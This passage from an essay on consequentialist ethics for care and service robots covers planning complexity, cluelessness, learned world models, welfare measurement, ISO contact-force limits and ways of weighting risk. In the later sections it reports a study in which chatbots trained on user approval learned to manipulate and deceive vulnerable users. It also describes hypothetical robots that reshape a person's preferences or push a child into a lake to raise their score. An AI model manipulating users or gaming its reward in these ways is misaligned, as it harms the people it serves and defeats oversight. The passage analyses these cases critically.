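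In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examines how this kind of growth affects moral theories. Stenseke first gives the agent an imaginary oracle that instantly reports how good the outcome of any act or plan would be, so the agent only has to compare outcomes, not predict them. Finding the best of n single acts takes n questions to the oracle, and finding the best plan of up to two acts takes about n². If a plan can contain any number of the acts, each used at most once, the number of questions grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ − 1. If the order of the acts also matters, it grows even faster, in line with the factorial n!. Four possible acts give 15 unordered plans and 64 ordered ones, while ten give 1,023 and 9,864,100.

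These counts assume that the value of a plan may be unrelated to the values of its parts, so any plan the agent skips could be the best one. Stenseke compares this to a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are each delicious alone but disgusting together. If values added up, the agent could take every act with a positive value and finish after n questions.

Most real problems have some structure that a planner can use. In the ten-step example, suppose the result of each move depends only on the time, where the robot is and where it goes next. The planner then needs to keep only the best route to each place at each step. This takes about 8,100 evaluations and cuts the planning time from 310,000 years to a little over two minutes, which is still far too slow when somebody is walking toward a hole. The shortcut helps less once people react to the robot, because the route it took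 then affects where everybody else is standing.

### What the hardness results assume

Without the oracle, the robot has to make its own predictions. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no variables, from whether it is raining on a public holiday, through the number of train operators on duty and their stress, to whether a runaway trolley hits somebody. A network this small is easy to handle, but for networks in general, calculating the exact probability of an event is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. A fast method for either task would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power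 of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.

Planning in a changing world that the robot can only partly observe is harder still. The problem is PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. It becomes undecidable over an unlimited future, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The undecidability result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, but it concerns an infinite future. The NP-hardness results rule out a fast general method only if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Stenseke also writes that PSPACE-hard problems stay intractable whether or not P = NP. That claim is too strong, because nobody has proved that P ≠ PSPACE.

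Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem need not take exponential time, because a running time can grow faster than every fixed power of the input size n and still grow more slowly than an exponential.

Worst-case results have little direct bearing on a robot in a corridor, because they are about methods that must handle every possible case, including contrived ones. Exact calculation is fast if each event in a network depends only on the one before it. Approximation is also fast if the network contains no probabilities near 0, but that condition is hard to meet in safety work because serious accidents are rare. Stenseke also warns that a network simple enough to compute may misrepresent what causes what, and accepts that we can learn little about a driverless car from a complexity analysis unless it starts from that car's capacities.

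The results are evidence against a robot that could guarantee the best act in every situation, but they don't settle whether a robot could do well in a care home. They are also a poor reason to abandon consequentialism for another theory, because Stenseke finds similar difficulties in following general rules and in learning virtues.

### Effects nobody can foresee

More computing power would not enable a robot to foresee what its act will lead to in a century. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The help changes when both people reach each later point on their way home by a few seconds. That delays or advances other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is partly an effect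 of the help. A robot that holds a door open will have effects of the same kind.

These effects spread over time rather than fading, because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. They are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose each effect is equally likely to add or subtract the same amount of value, independently of the others, like a coin toss. The average size of the total of n effects, ignoring its sign, then grows in proportion to √n. After a million effects, it is about 800 times the size of a single one. Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another. In 2000, James Lenman used this kind of ignorance as an objection to consequentialism.

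Greaves replies that acts should be judged by expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If the two stories are equally probable, they cancel out, and the foreseeable effects determine which act has the higher expected value.

Lenman objects that this depends on the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. Applied without restriction, the principle contradicts itself. Somebody who knows only that a book has a single-coloured cover could give red a probability of 1/2, because the cover is either red or not red, or 1/n, because it is one of n colours. Greaves grants this but argues that some restricted version must be true, since nobody could draw conclusions from a medical trial without one.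 *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that the principle has no independent defence, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether. This seems a good enough answer to Lenman's objection in the case of a robot holding a door.

It is not good enough for what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where there are serious reasons to expect good long-run effects, serious reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out malaria bednets. Saving children's lives probably affects population size, and people disagree in good faith about whether a larger population is better or worse. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.

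*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where robots do the fetching and carrying, so the staff have time to talk to residents. The home might instead employ fewer staff. Whoever buys the robots has to consider that possibility, but a robot deciding how to hand over a glass of water does not.

Some philosophers doubt the picture of the future that the argument starts from. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Derek Shiller (2021) argues that if chance events are everywhere, the effects of an act dissipate within a short time. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that the phrase "the consequences of an act" makes no sense on one reading, and on another presupposes something startling about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

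### The grasshopper with a gun

Forecasts of the next few seconds can fail too, if the designer left something out. Bench-Capon compares a consequentialist machine to a chess program, since both need a search procedure to generate consequences and a function to score them. Chess programs do this so well that such a machine would probably identify consequences better than a person, although in chess the rules fix every legal move and its result.

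In the designer's diagram of Bench-Capon's toy world, the grasshopper starves if the ant refuses to share its food. If the grasshopper has a gun, an ant that still reasons from the diagram will refuse and get shot. A person would notice the gun and reconsider, but that adaptability is much harder to build into software. A faster computer would not help the ant, because no path through its diagram includes a shooting. The Bristol engine makes the same kind of omission by assuming that people walk in straight lines.

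Rules do not solve this problem, because an ant that follows a rule against giving food to idlers also gets shot. Bench-Capon sees a difference only in how the ant is judged. A consequentialist has to say that it chose wrongly, perhaps excusably, while a deontologist can call it a martyr.

### Where to stop the forecast

The simplest adaptation is a short horizon, where the robot predicts the next few seconds or minutes and ignores everything later. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) defend something similar for people in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, arguing that it can be rational to decide by rules of thumb that ignore the far future, even if the far future matters most.

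Greaves's argument justifies leaving out later effects only when the evidence doesn't point either way, and for some later effects it does. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if the choice makes it more or less likely in a definite way, even if it remains very improbable. If a robot parks a laundry trolley in front of a fire exit, the trolley will probably never hurt anyone, and certainly not in the next ten seconds, but it makes a death by fire more likely. A robot that looks only ten seconds ahead gives that added risk no weight.

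A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it scores the positions where its search stops. A robot could likewise score the state it would leave behind, with penalties for blocked exits, wet floors and pills within a child's reach. This takes little computation and would probably catch many hazards, but someone has to think of each one beforehand.

A designer can limit the area over which a robot predicts effects, as well as the time. If the robot moves at 1 metre a second and people walk at 1.5, the two can close a gap of at most 25 metres in ten seconds, so a robot predicting collisions over that time can ignore anybody further away. The same limit would be wrong for a robot that can set off an alarm or send a message, because those acts can affect people beyond it. A utilitarian can accept such a boundary as a limit on what the robot computes, as long as nobody takes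 it to mean that people outside it matter less.

### Dominance instead of probabilities

Even within ten seconds, the robot may not know how likely each outcome is. Bench-Capon discusses John Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, which does not require probabilities. One act strongly dominates another if its results are at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. An act is right if no alternative strongly dominates it.

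Suppose a robot meets a woman in a corridor and can't tell which way she will step. With invented scores, where 10 is a smooth pass and 0 is a collision, the options might look like this:

| Robot's act | She walks straight on | She steps to the robot's left | She steps to the robot's right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Pass on the left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pass on the right | 10 | 10 | 0 |
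| Go straight on | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Waiting strongly dominates going straight on, so going straight on is wrong under this test. All the other acts are right, including two that might knock her over. Greaves considers a similar test for agents who can't settle on one set of probabilities. It permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every set of probabilities the agent takes seriously.

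Dominance is safe to use but weak, and it gets weaker as the designer lists more states. If the designer adds a state in which a shelf is about to fall on the spot where the robot would wait, waiting no longer dominates any other act. The test also doesn't reduce the amount of simulation, because the robot still needs the result of every act in every state. Bench-Capon points out that Horty assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, so this test fails in the gun case too.

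### Simulators that learn

The Bristol group wrote its simulator by hand. Many newer robots use a learned world model, a program trained on recordings to predict, often as video, what will happen if the robot makes a given movement. Nobody has to specify every way a cup can fall, but the recordings limit what the model can predict. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes safe interaction as underexplored and warns that such models may not generalise to rare, safety-critical situations outside their training data.

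*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that predicts the result of each movement and checks it for risk before acting. The robot's controller proposes about a second of motion, its video model generates images of the result, and a small separate network scores the risk in 32 milliseconds. If the risk is too high, the robot retreats a little and tries again. To train the risk network, Shan and colleagues deliberately spoiled good demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip on an object, and recorded what happened. This gave them about 25,000 labelled examples. Roughly 7,400 showed collisions, drops or other hazards, such as a knife touching a person's hand, and the rest were safe.

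On 1,352 new examples, the network's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on hazardous and harmless movements, was 92.1%. On four tasks it had not trained on, this fell to 75.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Shan and colleagues also counted how many runs included a hazardous event:

| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks (400 runs) | 27.0% | 10.8% |
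| Simulation, unfamiliar tasks (400 runs) | 29.8% | 17.3% |
| Physical arm, staged hazards (60 runs) | 43 runs | 6 runs |

The check barely affected how often the robot finished its task. Looking ahead accounts for only part of the gain. A version given the current scene and the planned movement, but no predicted images, still cut the 27.0% to 16.8%. Predicted images helped most with slips and falls, which the planned movement alone doesn't reveal.

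These are good results for a hard problem, but they fall well short of what a care home would need. In the simulated runs the network stopped 82.0% of hazardous movements and 5.3% of harmless ones. If one movement in a hundred were hazardous, about six in seven of the movements it stopped would be harmless, and the robot would still carry out nearly a fifth of the hazardous ones. Rachman and colleagues similarly point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. The forecast also covers only about a second, less than the Bristol robots managed in their much simpler world, and the robot checks one proposal instead of comparing several.

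Testers can use slower and longer simulations, because they don't need an answer before the robot moves. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapted the video generator Veo to show what a two-armed robot would do over eight seconds, and compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight versions of the control software accurately, though it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also predicted which changes to the scene would lower the best version's success rate most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

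The team looked for dangerous behaviour by editing hazards into images of the scene. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it did so even though scissors were lying on it. A real robot did the same when the team recreated both scenes with props. This shows that the simulator can reveal real dangers, but the team does not report how many it misses or how many it predicts wrongly. In the simulation, objects sometimes appear from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

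A learned model also makes planning far ahead riskier. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that errors can build up over a sequence of predictions, and that a planner tends to favour acts whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If each second of a forecast has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten seconds will be right only 60% of the time. If a model has a 1% chance of mistaking each dangerous plan for a safe one, also independently, the chance that at least one looks safe is 26% among 30 dangerous plans, and among 1,000 it is almost certain. Searching more plans can therefore lead a robot to choose a worse one.

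One remedy is for the robot to track how wrong its model has been. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that compares the model's predictions with what the robot then observes, and switches to a cautious backup sooner when the errors grow. In tests with a simulated arm, it had the fewest failures of the methods compared and finished a similar share of tasks. But the filter can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, and the first wrong prediction might be enough to cause serious harm.

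## Measuring what is good or bad for a person

Even if a robot could perfectly predict what will happen, it would still need a way to measure how good or bad each outcome is for each person. The Bristol robots used danger scores, which worked because the only source of harm in the arena was a single marked spot. In a care home, most of what matters to people has little to do with where they are.

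### What a robot would have to detect

Suppose Ruth, who lives in a care home, tells a robot that she would rather have lunch in her room than in the dining room. The robot can bring her lunch there, or it can encourage her to join the others. Which is better for her depends partly on what welfare is.

If welfare is pleasure, the robot has to predict how Ruth will feel in each case. It could look for clues in her face, voice and heart rate, but a fast heartbeat can come from delight as well as fear. Not all pleasures are bodily. LibreTexts' *Utilitarianism* describes the philosopher Fred Feldman's view that psychological pleasures, such as enjoying a book, are good in themselves. These are hard for a robot to observe, because someone absorbed in a novel can look much the same as someone bored by it.

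If welfare is getting what one wants, Ruth has already told the robot a good deal. But she may not know that an old friend is visiting the dining room today. Many preference utilitarians count what a person would want if she knew the facts, so the robot has to work out what Ruth believes, spot the mistake, and estimate what she would have said without it. It also needs to know how much she cares, which it can't tell from a plain "no thanks".

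If welfare is a list of goods, the robot can check some items fairly easily. For example, it can count how often Ruth talks to other people, although this doesn't show whether she has friends. On this account, something can also be good for Ruth even if she neither wants it nor enjoys it, and that idea is uncomfortable to build into a machine that controls what she has for lunch.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that machines should serve preferences, partly because it seems impossible to define pleasure for every kind of agent without referring to what the agent prefers. Preferences do seem the most practical target for a robot, since people express them all the time. The essay also gives a general answer to horror stories about utilitarian machines, which is that a machine that satisfies preferences won't carry out a plan that leads to something nobody wants. This answer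 works only if the machine doesn't change people's preferences.

### Comparing one person with another

Gips writes the value of an outcome as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the welfare of person i and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. Even with equal weights, the sum makes sense only if a unit of p is the same amount of welfare for everyone. The robot also has to predict each pᵢ before it acts.

People's choices don't supply such a unit. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numbers, called utilities, from a person's choices between gambles. Ruth's worst option, staying in bed, might get 0, and her best, a walk in the garden, 1. If she is indifferent between watching television for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the walk and a 40% chance of bed, television gets 0.6. But the 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. Her numbers would describe her choices equally well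 if we multiplied them all by ten or added five to each.

Suppose the robot has time either to set up Ruth's television or to arrange a video call for another resident, Tom. The television would move Ruth from 0 to 0.6 on her scale, and the call would move Tom from 0 to 0.5 on his, so helping Ruth gives the higher total. Doubling all Tom's numbers would make the call worth 1 and put Tom first, even though Tom would still make the same choices.

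In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can settle whether one person gets more satisfaction than another, so such comparisons have no place in economic science. Many economists then relied on the Pareto test, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Compared with doing nothing, helping Ruth and helping Tom both pass this test, but it doesn't rank one above the other.

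John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, replied in the 1950s that people compare each other's welfare all the time, by imagining themselves with the other person's position and tastes. He thought such comparisons could be correct or mistaken, because tastes have causes, such as upbringing and biology, and the same psychological laws apply to everyone. Two observers who knew enough about Ruth and Tom should therefore agree on who would gain more. An impartial observer would imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected, and choose the outcome with the highest expected utility, which is also the one with the highest average utility.

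Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe choices between gambles, and that nobody has shown that they measure welfare. If Tom is more cautious than Ruth, his utilities will differ from hers even if they enjoy everything equally. John Broome questioned the appeal to psychological laws because people can know what causes one another's preferences without sharing them. Two fully informed observers could still disagree about whether it is better to be a contented homebody or a restless traveller.

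Both objections seem sound, but neither shows that comparison is impossible. Nobody seriously doubts that a man with his hand trapped in a door is worse off than a woman whose tea has gone cold. A robot that could make only such easy comparisons would still be useful, though it could not settle the case of Ruth and Tom.

Designers can put different people's preferences on a common scale by scoring each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. This goes wrong when the stakes differ. If Ruth is choosing between tea and coffee while Tom is waiting for pain relief, Ruth's preferred drink counts as much as Tom's relief. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, which leans toward a preference view, leaves open how to compare the strength of different agents' preferences.

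### Jeremy

In the mid-2000s Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen built a program that simply gave everyone the same scale. Jeremy, named after Bentham, advised people on which act to choose. For each act, the user entered how many people it would affect and, for each of them, the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from 2 to −2), how long it would last and how probable it was. Jeremy then calculated

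total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

and recommended the act with the highest total. Suppose a care worker asks whether to send the robot on a walk with Ruth or to have it set up Tom's call, and enters these invented figures:

| Act | Person | Intensity | Hours | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with Ruth | Ruth | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Walk with Ruth | Tom | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
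| Set up Tom's call | Tom | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Set up Tom's call | Ruth | −1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The walk totals 1.7 and the call 1.2, so Jeremy recommends the walk. This recommendation depends on a guess that Tom's disappointment would last two hours. If it lasted four, the walk's total would drop to 0.7 and Jeremy would recommend the call.

The Andersons argued that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person, because it makes fewer mistakes in arithmetic, doesn't favour its friends, and can prompt the user to consider more options. Those are real advantages, but the first two matter only once somebody has supplied the numbers. The scale is also a problem because its lowest score is −2, so an hour of agony counts for less than three hours of an annoyance rated −1.

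Bentham's own list of factors, as Lander University sets it out, also includes propinquity (how soon the feeling comes), fecundity (whether it leads to more of the same) and purity (whether the opposite feeling follows). A user could cover fecundity and purity by entering later feelings separately, but would have to make more guesses.

Many robots now learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical score called reward. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that this technique implicitly builds a crude hedonistic act utilitarianism into the machine. The comparison is fair in that the program maximises a total. But a designer can give reward for anything, including delivering parcels, so the total need not include anyone's pleasure or any other aspect of their welfare.

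### How hard a robot may touch somebody

For industrial robots that may touch people, safety engineers limit the force and pressure of the contact. They mostly don't try to add up pleasures and pains. The best-known limits appeared in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. Some come from a study of pain, but most are provisional estimates from earlier published research.

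Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the pain thresholds of 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body (DGUV, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*). DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, paid for the work. A machine pressed a probe against the skin with steadily increasing force while a film on the probe recorded the pressure. Participants signalled with a button when they reached their pain threshold (DGUV, *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)*, 2015).

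Pain thresholds varied widely between people and between parts of the body. The median was 58 newtons at the pad of the index finger, but a tenth of people felt pain there below 35 newtons and another tenth felt it only above 102. The median at the jaw muscle was 15 newtons. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small bruises, which supports DGUV's conclusion that pain thresholds are a safe limit for healthy people. DGUV adds that the results don't readily apply to people who are ill.

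Setting a pain limit means choosing one value from a range of test results. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* describes the third quartile as the representative value under ISO/TS 15066. Three-quarters of people in such a sample would feel pain at or below that level. That choice is defensible if the aim is to prevent injury, but not if the aim is for hardly anybody to feel pain. In that paper's tests, people began to feel pain below the specification's limits, and the maximum they could bear was above them. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on 37 people and found that results differ considerably between studies because each uses different contact conditions.

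A robot can't control directly how hard it will hit somebody, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the calculation. They treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed. By then the collision has turned ½μv² of the robot's energy of motion into energy stored in the spring, where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H). A spring pushing back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest permissible speed:

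v_max = F_max / √(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 treats a forearm as a mass of 2 kg. With invented but plausible figures of 10 kg for the robot, 300 newtons for the force limit and 40,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness, the reduced mass μ is about 1.67 kg and the robot may move at about 1.2 metres a second. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so a limit that protects the most sensitive tenth of finger pads allows only about a third of the speed that would suit the least sensitive tenth.

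Zanella and colleagues point out several weak spots in the specification. It at least doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, on the grounds that tissue tolerates brief loads better. It also estimates the robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. This estimate is often too cautious, but in some arm positions it is too low, so the robot may move faster than is safe.

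The limits now appear unchanged in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the main standard for industrial robot applications. The annex is formally only guidance, but *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) notes that the main text refers to it and now requires firms to measure the forces and pressures of contact. The EU listed the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal safety requirements that the standard covers, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains.

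None of this applies to Ruth's robot, because ISO (2025) excludes healthcare, household products and service robots that the public can reach. The introduction in BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) also restricts the standard to workplaces where everyone present is a working adult. Other standards cover service robots, but using the factory limits in a care home would mean applying them to people much frailer than the Mainz volunteers.

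Pain limits spare the robot from comparing Ruth's pain with Tom's, because it only has to keep each person's pain below a fixed level. The limits don't help the robot weigh a painful bump against the fall that the bump would prevent.

### Harms that involve no force

A robot arm that stops two centimetres from somebody's face exerts no force on them, but it may still terrify them. A robot can stay within every pressure limit while lifting a man out of the bath, but he may still be embarrassed if visitors are watching. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson discuss a care robot whose watching seems to violate the privacy of the woman it looks after. The robot also promises to remind her when her favourite show is on, and Anderson and Anderson doubt that it could decide well if keeping the promise conflicted with a more important duty.

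Whether something counts as a harm, and whether a robot could detect it, depends on the account of welfare. Fear is the easiest case because it is unpleasant and people can report it. Suppose a robot films Ruth undressing and she never finds out. If only pleasure and pain count, nothing bad has happened to her, although a utilitarian would still object to the risk that the recording leaks. If preferences count, the filming is bad for her because she doesn't want to be filmed. Similarly, if a robot keeps a confused man calm by telling him his dead wife will visit tomorrow, the lie is bad for him if he doesn't want to be deceived. But his mood and heart rate would improve, and a robot that measured welfare by either would learn to keep lying.

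Researchers have concentrated on physical effects they can measure, such as force. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety. Fewer covered social and ethical issues such as trust, how safe people feel, and data protection.

### Learning what a person wants

Instead of writing down a value function, a designer can have the robot infer one from what people do. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose what they prefer, but not always. If U is how much Ruth values a drink, a common model gives the probability that she picks tea over coffee as

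P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_tea − U_coffee)))

where β measures how reliably she chooses the option she prefers. If Ruth picks tea nine times out of ten, β multiplied by the difference in value must be about 2.2. Her choices don't reveal how much of that is β. She may like tea a lot more and choose carelessly, or like it slightly more and choose carefully. So the robot can rank Ruth's drinks but still doesn't know how much a cup of tea matters to her, let alone how it compares with Tom's call.

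Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what somebody wants. Suppose Ruth never asks for a walk because nobody came the last few times she asked. A robot that learns from her requests will conclude that she doesn't like walks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of choosing. The same behaviour could come from a person who pursues her goals perfectly or from one who has the opposite goals and always fails. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick out the right one.

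In practice people do much better than this, because they assume that others are roughly like themselves. A designer can likewise build a robot to assume that people dislike pain, give up on requests that fail, and sometimes do things they regret. But behavioural data alone can't justify those assumptions, so part of the value function still comes from the designer.

### When the robot changes what people want

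A robot that serves Ruth every day will influence what she wants. Suppose a walk is worth 10 to her and an afternoon of television 2, but the robot manages to take her out only every other day, so aiming for walks averages 5 a day. If it keeps putting the television on, she may grow to like it, until an afternoon of it is worth 8 to her. A robot that scores each day by the preferences she has that day would then get 8 a day instead of 5 by changing her tastes, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate her.

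Scoring everything by her original preferences would prevent this, since television would still count as 2. But if Ruth came to love television on her own, the robot would still make her go for walks. Scoring by the preferences she ends up with is worse, because it rewards any change she later approves of, including one that amounts to brainwashing.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally compare eight ways of defining what a machine should aim for when preferences can change. They find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the machine too cautious to be much use. A shorter planning horizon helps somewhat, because a robot that considers only the next request gains nothing from slowly changing a person's tastes. But it also makes the robot overlook later harms, such as the danger of parking a trolley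 in front of a fire exit.

There is some evidence that machines find such strategies without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate the users who were easily manipulated, even when these were only 2% of all users, and behaved normally with the rest. The study involved neither robots nor care-home residents, but a robot that learns from its users' approval has the same incentive.

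A machine that can change people's preferences may be able to make them want something nobody wanted before. This undercuts the answer in the *Reducing Suffering* essay that a machine that satisfies preferences won't do what nobody wants.

### The robot that pushes a child into a lake

Some critics think scoring outcomes leaves out something that better measurement can't supply. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that gets a high score for saving a child's life and a small penalty when the child is in the water. If the robot is confident it can swim, it scores highest by pushing the child into a lake and then rescuing them. Yun et al. conclude that responsibility and accountability are hard to capture in standard utilities.

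The proposed remedy is to score whole sequences of events. In the example given, a state is worth 0.5 if the robot has rescued the child and −0.2 if the child is in the water. Adding up the states gives 0.3 for a single rescue and 0.6 if the robot pushes the child back in and carries out a second rescue. Averaging them gives 0.15 either way, so the robot neither gains nor loses by pushing. A third method adds up the values of the bad states after the starting one and divides by the total number of bad states, including the starting one. This correctly ranks the single rescue (0) above the version with the push (−0.1), but standing beside the lake and doing nothing also scores 0.

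Yun and colleagues list nine properties that such a scoring method might have. None of their three methods has all nine, and no method could, because two of the properties contradict each other. One requires a sequence with a single state to score 0, and another requires its score to equal the value of that state.

A consequentialist can also reply that the original scores were wrong, because a rescue only prevents a loss and doesn't leave the child better off than if they had stayed safe. Suppose a dry, safe child scores 0, a wet and frightened one −0.1 and a drowned one −1. Pushing a safe child in and then rescuing them makes the outcome worse by 0.1, while rescuing a child who fell in makes it better by 0.9 than letting them drown. These scores distinguish the two cases without assigning a number to blame.

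A robot that knocks a man over and a robot that fails to catch him may leave him with the same bruise. Many people would judge the first more harshly, but a score based only on the man's welfare can't reflect that difference. A designer could add a penalty for harm that the robot itself causes, since a consequentialist ranking can include almost anything. Accountability is harder to include because it concerns what people do after the harm. Lowering the robot's score doesn't settle who explains the harm, who pays for it, or who has to fix the machine.

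## Adding up benefits and harms across people

Even if a robot can predict what each act will lead to and score how well each person will fare on a common scale, it still has to combine those scores into one ranking of the acts, because the act that is best for one person is often worse for another. The Bristol robot added the scores, which is partly why it went to the person furthest from danger. Utilitarians also add, but other consequentialists combine the scores differently.

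### Whose welfare gets how much weight

Different weights in Gips's weighted sum of welfare, Σ wᵢpᵢ, produce different moral theories. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everybody else 0. An altruist gives himself 0 and everybody else a positive weight. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Gips notes the common objection that utilitarianism may maximise the total at the expense of "some unfortunate souls". One remedy is to give more weight to people who start out worse off.

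Suppose a delivery robot can save its owner ten minutes by squeezing past a woman on a narrow pavement. The time saved benefits the owner by 2, and the fright and jostling harm the woman by 5. A robot that counts only its owner squeezes past. With equal weights, the total is −3, so the robot waits. It would squeeze past if the owner's weight were more than 2.5 times the woman's, and a designer who favours the worse off might set it that high if the owner were seriously ill. The 2 already includes anything the parcel does for his illness, so the extra weight reflects a separate judgement that a gain matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off.

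The weight a robot gives its own interests matters only if the robot has welfare. Gips asks whether robots, fetuses, whales and people in terminal comas could count as persons, and leaves the question open. In practice, a "selfish" robot is one that favours its owner or passengers.

Utilitarianism gives the owner no extra weight, so taken literally it would have the robot leave its owner whenever a stranger needed it more. A utilitarian can still let the robot spend most of its time on the owner, because it knows his routine and because few people would buy a robot that kept leaving. These reasons justify favouring the owner when the robot gives help, but they don't justify endangering the woman on the pavement, who is hurt just as badly whoever owns the robot.

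Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested three ways of weighting risk in a simulated self-driving car across 683 traffic scenarios. The egoistic car minimised the risk to itself, the altruistic car minimised the risk to other road users, and the collective car minimised the average of the two. All three also tried to make progress along their routes. The formulas scale the two risks so that the collective setting amounts to an equal-weight sum over all road users. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of the traffic, while the other two waited.

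Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic car had the highest total risk because it put itself in so much more danger. The collective car was built to minimise total risk and, as expected, had the lowest. The more useful finding is how little its passengers' risk rose, although the other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

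### One choice under four rules

People who give everyone's interests equal weight can still disagree about which action is best. Suppose a self-driving car with two passengers can pass a cyclist in two ways. Path A gives each of the three people a 0.04 chance of serious injury. Path B gives the cyclist a 0.10 chance and each passenger a 0.005 chance.

| Rule | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
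| Plain sum of the risks | 0.12 | 0.11 | B |
| Extra weight for the worse off (sum of squared risks) | 0.0048 | 0.01005 | A |
| Worst off first (highest individual risk) | 0.04 | 0.10 | A |
| Strict priority for the cyclist | 0.04 | 0.10 | A |
| Strict priority for the passengers | 0.04 each | 0.005 each | B |

The plain sum is the expected number of injuries. The only argument for path B is that, if cars faced this choice a hundred times, it would injure about 11 people, while path A would injure about 12.

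Squaring makes each extra bit of risk count for more when the person already bears a lot. Any exponent above about 1.13 is enough to change the answer to A. But squaring is a crude stand-in for Gips's extra weight for the less fortunate, because it depends only on the risks in this one encounter. For example, the cyclist may be rich and healthy, while one of the passengers may be on the way to chemotherapy.

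The worst-off rule, or maximin, comes from John Rawls's theory of justice, where it applies to the basic institutions of a society. Applied to single decisions, it can lead to much more harm overall. Suppose path B gave the cyclist a risk of 0.041 and the passengers none at all. The rule would still favour A, nearly tripling the expected injuries to lower the cyclist's risk by one in a thousand. Squaring would favour B, which seems the better answer.

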